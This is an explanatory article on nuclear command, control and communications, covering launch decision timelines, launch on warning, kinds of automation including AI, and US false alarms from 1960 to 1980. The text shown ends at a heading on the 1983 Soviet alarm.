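# Artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

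## What a nuclear command system does and how fast it must work

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it. Most public knowledge is about the American one, which comprises perhaps 250 separate ground, air and space systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The military services added pieces over some seventy years as new weapons and threats appeared, without an overall design.

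The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists them as monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, force direction (getting orders carried out and preventing the use of weapons without orders) and force management (assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces). Planning and force management go on every day. In an attack, the other three would happen in sequence and under time pressure.

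### From detection to launch

US infrared satellites detect a launch first. They watch the whole surface of the Earth for the heat of rocket engines, which burn for the first four to seven minutes of a long-range missile's flight. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) puts the first detection at about one minute after launch. The data go simultaneously to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Later in the flight, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom pick up the missile itself. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), which draws on interviews with former officials, gives these radars a range of 3,000 miles and a first contact about ten minutes after launch, though the exact time depends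 on where the missile came from. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

Attack assessment means judging whether a warning is real and, if so, how large the attack is, where it comes from and what it is aimed at. On Blair's schedule, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report about four minutes after launch whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are heading for North America. At that point they have satellite data and any available intelligence, but no radar track. Radar matters because of a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles should confirm an attack. A reflection that fools an infrared detector, for example, should not affect a radar. Even when both sensors agree, neither can tell a nuclear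 warhead from a conventional one on the same type of missile, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty" in early warning.

If confidence is medium or high, a telephone or video conference begins. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that duty officers first consult specialists, then more senior people, and add the president when the situation calls for it. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of those steps and bring the president in immediately. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers join if they can. Blair noted that in exercises and real events some fail to join in time, and that those who do would listen in silence unless the president asked for their views.

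The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president needs no other official's consent, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one of these, ask Strategic Command to develop a new one, or wait. In a crisis, a new option is feasible only for a small strike, because lawyers and planners must still review it. To give an order, the president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit". The code proves to the officers receiving the order that the speaker is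 the president. It does not launch weapons, although many people believe it does.

Those officers turn the choice into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the authentication codes with sealed ones in their own safes. Five two-officer crews share control of each squadron of 50 land-based Minuteman III missiles. At the appointed time, each crew turns its keys together to cast a "vote", and two votes are enough to launch the missiles. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

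By then enemy warheads might have destroyed the Pentagon and Omaha, so the system's last function is to keep a leader in contact with whatever forces survive, and to carry orders to stop as well as orders to fire. Two kinds of aircraft serve this purpose. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, is a flying command post. The E-6B relays orders to submerged submarines and can launch Minuteman missiles if the underground crews cannot. Hardened communications satellites link both aircraft to the forces. Accounts differ on how ready the E-4B is. Cortino and Murphy say at least one of the four is always in the air, while Knight-Boyle and Blair describe one on alert, which Knight-Boyle says could take off within minutes.

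### Positive and negative control

Two demands shape every step of that sequence. Positive control is the assurance that forces will use their weapons when properly ordered, and negative control is the assurance that the weapons will never be used otherwise, whether through accident, theft or unauthorized action. American officials call this the "always/never" requirement, and Cortino and Murphy describe its halves as opposing outcomes.

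The missile crews' vote is a small example. If a single crew could launch a squadron, two deluded or coerced officers could launch it without authorization. If all five crews had to agree, one refusal or one destroyed bunker would block a lawful order. The two-vote rule falls between these but closer to "always", because the missiles would still launch if three of the five crews refused. The unlock codes make unauthorized launch harder, but they also make a lawful launch less certain. They arrive inside the launch order, so a Minuteman crew that has received nothing cannot unlock its missiles, and a broken communications link can leave the force unable to launch.

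A state that fears losing its leader in the first minutes of an attack can let lower commanders fire on their own judgment, which makes retaliation more certain but also makes unwanted use more likely. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that such arrangements can lead to nuclear use even when neither side has crossed the other's red lines. An article in War on the Rocks warns that drilling operators to expect a surprise attack could also bias them towards "always" and so towards an unnecessary war. Blair wrote that he knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

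### How many minutes the leader has

The most detailed public schedule is Blair's. He knew the procedures from serving as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, but he later became the best-known critic of rapid launch and was arguing against it. In his scenario, Russia attacks the United States with land-based missiles, and the president wants to fire the Minuteman force before it is hit.

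| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect, teams give first assessment | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| Officers notify the president, convene advisers, brief | 4 to 10 | 6 |
| President deliberates | 10 to 17 | 7 |
| President gives order, Pentagon checks identity and transmits | 17 to 20 | 3 |
| Crews authenticate, target and unlock | 20 to 22 | 2 |
| Missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 5 |
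| First Russian warheads land | 27 to 30 | |

The leader's time is what remains after subtracting everything else from the flight time. With the earliest impact at 27 minutes:

27 − 4 − 6 − 3 − 2 − 5 = 7 minutes

If the first warheads land at 30 minutes, the same subtraction gives ten.

Some of these figures are better established than others. The flight time of about 30 minutes follows from distance and speed, and nobody seriously disputes it. The time for assessment and briefing is less certain because it depends on how clear the signals are and how quickly someone can reach the president. The launch procedures are secret, and public accounts of them rely heavily on Blair. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes him as saying that Minuteman missiles fire two minutes after the order and submarines 15. Knight-Boyle also cites him for the two minutes, and he was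 the source for The Japan Times (2017) report that a president would have at most ten minutes. Because these accounts share a source, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. An older figure comes from a different source, a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified documents. The report put the time from presidential decision to missiles at high altitude at about seven minutes. This is compatible with Blair's schedule, in which the first missile leaves about five minutes after the decision and the last about ten.

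Estimates of how long the leader has to decide vary more. Some analysts say "less than 10 minutes", according to the Congressional Research Service. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes". The estimates may differ partly because of how long the president waits for confirmation. In Blair's timeline, the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, within the president's decision window. A president who acts on satellite data alone has about seven minutes, but waiting for the radars could leave as few as two.

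Missiles from submarines close to the coast might arrive in half the time, or about 15 minutes. Blair's fixed steps add up to 20 minutes, so on his figures the president would have no time to decide. Skipping the conference and briefing entirely would leave one minute. The officers would have to shorten the procedure drastically to reply before the missiles landed.

### Launch on warning and second strike

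This calculation applies to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way during the Cold War. But Blair reported that Strategic Air Command, the predecessor of Strategic Command, used that term for a launch that waited until someone had confirmed the attack. The option grew out of the missile and satellite programmes of the 1950s to 1970s, and officials have argued over it ever since.

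The alternative is a second strike: retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. Silos are at known, fixed locations, which is why Minuteman missiles are the weapons under pressure to launch quickly. Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and submarines at sea are hard to find. On Blair's schedule, US submarines would not begin firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, several minutes after warheads had started landing. A second strike also requires a leader and communications that survive. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) proposed giving up both launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons, and building a command system robust enough for retaliation alone.

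Time pressure could lead a president to leave a real attack unanswered or to respond to a false one, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2019) analysis. It proposes an option to "decide under attack", in which the president orders a delayed response. Defenders of prompt launch reply that presidents can already choose to wait, that having both options strengthens deterrence, and that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Other nuclear decisions might allow hours or days for consultation, for example if a war in Europe escalated or if the United States were considering using nuclear weapons first.

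### Four kinds of automation

Machines already perform many of these steps, and writers often call very different machines "AI". *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) provides a useful inventory, but it classes expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules to a case) as deterministic in one passage and describes them as learning from experience in another. For nuclear command, it helps to distinguish four things.

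Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a person wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. A program that raises an alert when a heat source exceeds a set brightness works this way, and so does a launch circuit that releases missiles on two votes. Engineers can inspect and test the rules, which is why nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems. The rules can still be wrong, or the system can receive bad data. This kind of automation can be used in detection, in formatting and checking orders, and in the launch equipment.

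Statistical tracking deals with measurements that contain error. A radar never gets a missile's position exactly right, so the computer predicts where the missile should be next, compares the prediction with the new measurement and settles on a point between them:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1, and it is closer to 1 when the measurements are more accurate relative to the prediction. Repeating the calculation many times produces a path, which can be extended backwards to estimate the launch point and forwards to estimate the impact area, each with a margin of error. The method relies on a model of how the object moves, so it works well for ballistic warheads but not for gliding weapons that change course in flight, because their future path depends partly on how they were programmed. Tracking is part of detection and attack assessment.

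In machine learning, software adjusts its behaviour to fit data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Older methods use features that an expert has chosen, such as the brightness and duration of a flash. Deep learning finds its own features by passing raw data through many layers of simple calculations. Machine-learning software could classify sensor signals, combine reports from many sensors, flag an intrusion in a network or predict which piece of equipment will fail next. These tasks are part of detection, attack assessment and force management. Mishra and Reiner cite NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for its operators.

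Language models are machine-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. They can summarize reports, translate, answer questions and draft plans, but may give different answers to the same question. In nuclear command, they could be used to pull together intelligence for an attack assessment, prepare the briefing for the conference, or draft a new strike option when none of the prepared ones fits. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now going into nuclear command as narrow, with each tool doing one bounded task, but they expect broader systems within four or five years that generate and compare courses of action in seconds. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, which means a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it.

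## Computers, launch on warning and presidential authority, 1950s to 1970s

The United States first used computers for nuclear warning in its air defences. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force prepared for bombers to come over the Arctic, and it doubted that its radar network could cope with a large raid. Radar operators read out aircraft positions by telephone to plotters, who marked them on a board by hand. Engineers at MIT designed a replacement, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), and its first centre opened in 1958. Radars sent their returns over telephone lines to a computer, which joined successive returns into tracks and calculated the course an interceptor should fly to meet a target. Operators at screens still decided whether a track was hostile, whether to shoot and what to send against it.

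SAGE was out of date almost as soon as the Air Force completed it in December 1961, because Soviet missiles could destroy its centres. The Air Force had dropped its plan for hardened centres in March 1960 because of the cost, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. They quote an earlier historian who found it ironic that SAGE was complete at about the time plans for operating without it became firm.

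### Radars for missiles

The Air Force shelved a $1.3 billion proposal for missile-warning radars in 1955, but revived the idea within weeks of the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. The resulting Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had sites at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, describes search antennas 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing through both gave the computer two positions and the time between them. Because a ballistic missile coasts once its engines stop, that was enough to estimate the rest of its path and predict the impact point to within 300 miles. A second type of radar would then follow individual objects and rule out false alarms.

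The displays at NORAD in Colorado showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact and an alarm level, but officers had to judge whether the attack was real. The planners promised at least 15 minutes' warning, which became the standard for Strategic Air Command's bombers. Half of the bombers stood ready on the ground in the early 1960s, and Wainstein and colleagues note that as many as 200 could take off in the busiest minute. A commander could launch them on a doubtful warning because he could call them back. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a newspaper report on a later false signal that sent bombers to their runways, estimated that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the warning before sending a final order to attack.

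During the 1960s, Strategic Air Command also installed a computer network that carried orders to bases and missile crews and collected reports on which weapons were ready. Telephone and teletype operators had previously done this work. The commander still chose what to send, and crews still had to authenticate an order before acting on it.

### The moon alarm of 5 October 1960

Thule began initial operations around 1 October 1960 with four search radars and no tracking radar. According to Ray, the Air Force did not declare the site fit even for manual operation until 31 December. Four or five days after initial operations began, the moon rose in front of the antennas and the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest level at the time.

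The computer received returns from the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, from the upper one. A missile would follow the same sequence much faster. At a distance of 3,000 kilometres the fans are about 180 kilometres apart, which a rising missile would cover in a minute or so. The distance was misleading too. Radar measures distance by timing an echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

*Reaching for the Moon*, Time's profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, reports that he diagnosed the fault by telephone from his home and that the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return. That delay corresponds to a distance of about 390,000 kilometres. An echo from the edge of the radar's range takes only about 0.03 seconds, so the radar would have sent dozens more pulses before the moon's echo arrived. The echo appeared to come from something within missile range because it was timed from the latest pulse.

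The officers dismissed the alarm because the computer's output included no predicted impact points, which it should have given for real missiles. Wainstein and colleagues add that Strategic Air Command also treated the alarm as false.

Journalists described a more dramatic night. *Time* wrote of a "frantic flap" across the continent and bombers poised on runways. In a review of a television re-creation, *Time* said more than a hundred objects had appeared on the screens, while *4-Minute Nightmare* mentioned a single missile. In the popular version, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is in New York. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* adds that Clear and Fylingdales could not confirm the contact. This could not have been a clue that the alarm was false, because Clear did not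 open until 1961 and Fylingdales until 1963. Ray was an Air Force historian writing about an Air Force system, so his calm account may leave out some of the tension, but the dramatic versions disagree about how many objects were detected.

Many accounts also say that the computer reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Unlike the alarm level, this figure is not well supported by the available evidence. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives it without a source, and History News Network's *A History of Nuclear False Alarms* repeats it. Neither official history mentions it in its account of the alarm. Ray gives a figure of 99 per cent, but this was the share of attacks that planners expected the finished radars to detect, not the likelihood that a given alarm was true. Someone may later have turned "level five" into a probability, though this is a guess.

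Engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Vehicles driving near the antennas, test equipment, and satellites and their debris later caused other false alarms, which engineers fixed by the summer of 1961. The original requirement was to reject meteors and atmospheric effects, but powerful radar was so new that the designers overlooked the moon. The Pentagon's research and engineering office noted that an echo from the moon had been considered remarkable only a few years earlier (DDR&E, 1961). Wright points out that operators discovered the problem only by using the system, and he thinks rarer surprises may remain.

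### Satellites and the Soviet systems

BMEWS faced north and could miss missiles from submarines near the coast. The Air Force modified eight SAGE radars to watch for them, but these gave only three to seven minutes' warning. Another system bounced radio signals between the ground and the upper atmosphere across the Soviet Union and China, and detected the disturbance a rising missile caused. In 1966 and 1967 it detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or 94 per cent. But half of the system's initial reports were false, according to a 1969 White House briefing published by the National Security Archive.

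Infrared satellites offered an independent check. The first programme, MIDAS, launched experimental satellites from 1960 to 1966. Some failed, and sunlight reflected from clouds could resemble a rocket's flame. Its successor, the Defense Support Program, put its first operational satellite into orbit in 1971 and extended the possible warning time from 15 minutes to about 27. According to the White House briefing, there would be perhaps one false alarm a year.

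Machines could now detect launches, but they were more attractive as a way to assess an attack. Exercises had shown that leaders would know little more than roughly how many warheads were coming, when and where. Wainstein and colleagues contrast this limited information with the choices in the president's handbook, such as whether to strike only nuclear forces or cities as well, and whether to spare Moscow or Beijing. Satellites and better radars could help the president, who would still have to make the choice. In 1972, NORAD began linking the warning systems at its headquarters. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed that a fault in one computer there could affect them all.

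The Soviet Union automated similar tasks. It guided interceptors by computer, opened its first large missile-warning radars around 1970 and began testing Oko, its infrared satellite system, in 1972. Another system, Signal, sent orders automatically from headquarters to missile units, but leaders and officers still made the decisions. Soviet planners at first considered their sensors too poor for launch on warning. By the late 1970s US intelligence believed that 70 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to fire in about three minutes, although the expert Pavel Podvig thinks the necessary equipment may have come later. Historians disagree about whether launch on warning ever became central to Soviet plans.

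### Civilian control, locks and emergency rockets

The president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons began as a way to keep that decision from the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, President Harry Truman told his cabinet that nobody was to drop another atomic bomb without his order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission, and a National Security Council paper of 1948 left the decision on their use to the president. None of these measures put a check on the president himself, but with the weapons in storage and bombers hours from their targets, he would usually have had time to take advice.

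In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for an agreed procedure that would give Britain a say in decisions on retaliation, because American nuclear forces were based there. The resulting agreement left such decisions to "the circumstances at the time", and US officials assumed that an attack might leave no time to consult.

During the 1950s the military gradually took custody of nuclear weapons, and thousands went to Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who visited in 1960 found that little more than an American sentry kept foreign crews from using some of those weapons. In June 1962 President John Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These devices block a weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code, but they don't protect against a person who has the code and no good reason to use it. Early versions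 were mechanical combination locks, and later ones disabled themselves after too many wrong guesses.

The military resisted locks on nuclear weapons where they might delay a lawful launch, and American submarines could launch their missiles without externally supplied codes until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that Strategic Air Command had set its Minuteman unlock codes to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code to enable or launch a missile.

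Other arrangements served positive control. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut communications with the president or left no time to reach him. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, kept versions of these authorizations, although the arrangement weakened the principle that only the president could decide to use nuclear weapons.

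The Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from 1963 to 1991, used rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads to send orders when other communication links were broken. Crews recorded an order, loaded it into the transmitter and launched the rocket, which broadcast the order to bombers and missile crews over a wide area. The rocket substituted for ground relay stations, but people still had to issue the order, launch the rocket and carry out the order. Perimeter, a later Soviet system, by contrast sent commands directly to the missiles.

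### How launch on warning became an option

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to Eisenhower, argued that infrared warning would allow the United States to fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. National Security Council planners soon raised the main objection, that nobody could recall a missile launched on a false alarm. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, apparently agreed. A witness remembered him telling a general that the country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ride out an attack.

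Technology was nevertheless making launch on warning easier. Minuteman missiles used solid fuel, so crews did not have to fuel them before launch, and in 1962 the Air Force told Kennedy that the first 20 could launch within 30 seconds. Soviet missiles then became more numerous and accurate. If several warheads on one missile could each hit a silo, an attacker might destroy more missiles than it used. Officials disagreed about when this would become possible, but from about 1970 they treated Minuteman's vulnerability as a serious problem.

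Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary and later Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, thought that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on the silos unattractive. Paul Nitze, who served with him on the arms-control delegation, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. Analysts at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas considered the danger of a false alarm tiny because two different warning systems would have to fail together. Their reasoning works if the failures are independent. Suppose that each system raises one false alarm a year and that each alarm lasts ten minutes. They overlap if they begin within ten minutes of each other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600:

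20 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.00004 a year, or once in about 26,000 years

The result collapses if both systems feed a faulty computer, or if one event disturbs both sensors.

A 1978 Carter administration study found that the option to launch on warning might strengthen deterrence, but rejected it as a substitute for missiles that could survive an attack. The study said a president might be able to decide in minutes, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The Pentagon still added a launch-on-warning option that used only Minuteman missiles to the war plan on 1 October 1979. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, objected that its targets included Soviet silos that would already be empty. He also warned that the first explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. President Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive said that the United States would not rely irrevocably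 on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain.

### The dispute since the Cold War

George W. Bush, as a candidate, criticized keeping so many weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive, neither ended the option. Its defenders still use Brown's argument, and add that removing the option would make 400 known targets more tempting. Critics answer that submarines can retaliate whether or not the silos survive. In 1975, analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, wanted the technical ability to launch under attack for its deterrent value, but did not think saving the missiles was important enough to justify depending on it.

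Some critics would also take the missiles off alert, for example by adding steps that make a launch take hours. Defenders reply that both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. This is a serious objection to lowering alert levels, but it does not apply if a president keeps the missiles ready and decides not to fire before warheads land. Under that policy, a real attack would probably destroy many silo-based missiles.

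Defenders can point out that officers have caught every false alarm so far. This is evidence that the checks work, but few serious cases are on record, and most occurred when neither side expected war. Wright argues that high tension could change how officers and leaders read an ambiguous warning.

Faster attacks complicate the case for keeping the option to launch on warning. In 1981 Pentagon analysts studied an attack in which submarine missiles hit command posts and communications first. They found that those strikes would come only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, too soon for any combination of systems and procedures to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order. Supporters of the option could reply that an attacker would struggle to hit everything at once. If submarines fired first, missiles from the Soviet interior would still need many minutes to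 reach the silos. But this extra time would help only if a leader and the communications links survived the opening strikes.

Hypersonic glide vehicles present a different problem. Rockets launch them, so infrared satellites can still see the start of the flight, and over intercontinental distances they are not generally faster than ballistic missiles. They fly much lower, however, and ground radar cannot see through the curve of the Earth. For an object at height h, with R as the Earth's radius, the greatest distance at which a radar has a clear line of sight is about:

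distance = √(2Rh + h²)

This gives 3,700 kilometres for a warhead at a height of 1,000 kilometres, and 800 kilometres for a glider at 50 kilometres. At six kilometres a second, the warhead covers that distance in about ten minutes and the glider in just over two. A president who waited for ground radar to confirm the satellites' report would therefore lose most of the remaining time. Supporters of launch on warning see a need for better tracking from space, while opponents see another reason to rely on forces that do not have to launch quickly.

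### Should a second official have to agree?

In August 1974, during Richard Nixon's last days in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out an unusual order from the president. Schlesinger had no clear legal power to block such an order.

Since 2016, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized their use. Opponents say the bill would intrude on the president's powers as commander in chief and weaken the protection of allies, because the United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend them. Supporters answer that starting a nuclear war is the kind of decision the Constitution gives to Congress.

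Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested a narrower rule in 2018. Before a first use of nuclear weapons, the defence secretary would certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, but a refusal would still force the president to find a replacement in the middle of a crisis, which would take time and alert others.

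How much delay matters depends on who starts the process. The political scientist Peter Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that a military waking the president with news of an attack differs greatly from a president waking the military with an order to strike. In the first case, requiring a second signature might use up the few minutes available if the president intended to launch before impact. The argument from speed is much weaker in the second case because there is usually no incoming attack. Defenders of sole authority answer that an enemy preparing to fire could still create a deadline, and that only the president has been elected to make such a choice. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

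## False alarms and near-misses, 1979 to 1995

From January 1979 to June 1980, officers at American command posts held almost 4,000 conferences about signals from their warning systems. After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater studied these conferences and described three levels of response in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compare their data. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference adds the president. According to a White House table published by the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference would become a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD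 had medium or high confidence that the attack was real.

| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also pick up other sources of heat, which led to routine conferences. Officers also conferred when someone moved or adjusted a sensor. There were many real launches too, up to 600 a year by the late 1980s according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. The 147 possible threats averaged one every three or four days. Computer and communications faults produced false information much less often, perhaps two or three times a year, NORAD told the senators, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. Yet such faults caused two of the four threat assessment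 conferences.

The other two conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon detected a falling rocket body, which the system reported as a submarine missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the predicted impact was 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and Defense Secretary Harold Brown into the call. The experience made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That conference ended after five minutes, when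 officers established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

### The test data of 9 November 1979

According to the National Security Archive, American warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching less than six weeks after the Pentagon added its launch-on-warning option to the war plan. More than 200 of them appeared to come from submarines. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display looked exactly like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

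The 1979 false alarm at NORAD looked realistic because it came from simulated attack data. Engineers were testing software on NORAD's new computer system, known as 427M, and the data reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong exercise tape, and UPI (2019) still described the cause as a missile launch drill. The tape story is a distortion, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one.

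Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received data directly from some sensors as well as a processed version from NORAD. Within a minute, officers noticed that the two did not match. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Brown's explanation to Brzezinski. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively identified the attack as false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting to NORAD's formal assessment. Both figures are longer than the four minutes Blair's schedule allows for a first assessment.

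Meanwhile ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president. Accounts conflict on what the nuclear forces did. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists describes bomber crews boarding their aircraft. But Brown told President Jimmy Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear force to a higher state of alert. Brown's version is more likely to be right. Although he wanted to reassure Carter, he was writing a secret memorandum within two weeks of the event, and many officers could have contradicted him.

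The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the November alarm, but Kimball dates the call to 3 June. The number 2,200 also fits June better, because the fault that month was putting twos into a row of zeros. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him and may have merged the two incidents.

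After the November alarm, Brown banned connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, considered the American reply gratuitously insulting. He told his superiors that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

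### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a device that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

On 28 May the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. The alarm of 3 June lasted about half an hour, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). At 2:26 a.m. the screen showed two submarine missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command had ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Four minutes later the screen showed 2,020 missiles again. The Pentagon's screen stayed normal until twelve minutes into the alarm,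 when it showed 200 missiles and then another 220 that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD's staff could not see the false warnings they were sending out, because their own screen received its data by another route and showed nothing unusual. Officers at all the command posts still concluded within minutes that the warnings were wrong, because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

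The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, however, the conference also led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat and stayed up for several hours.

Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. A program that engineers had installed to catch the error failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes. GAO counted this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Brown's account and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom wrote that day, indicate that the response did not reach that level.

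Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip after several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. In July, however, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. The chip remains the best explanation, but the tests did not prove it.

NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format to test the lines. Engineers also added an error check. The sending computer calculates a short number from the message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If a zero has become a two on the way, the results will usually differ. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

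Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real one. But he trusted the people using the system. Time quotes a later memorandum in which he saw "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

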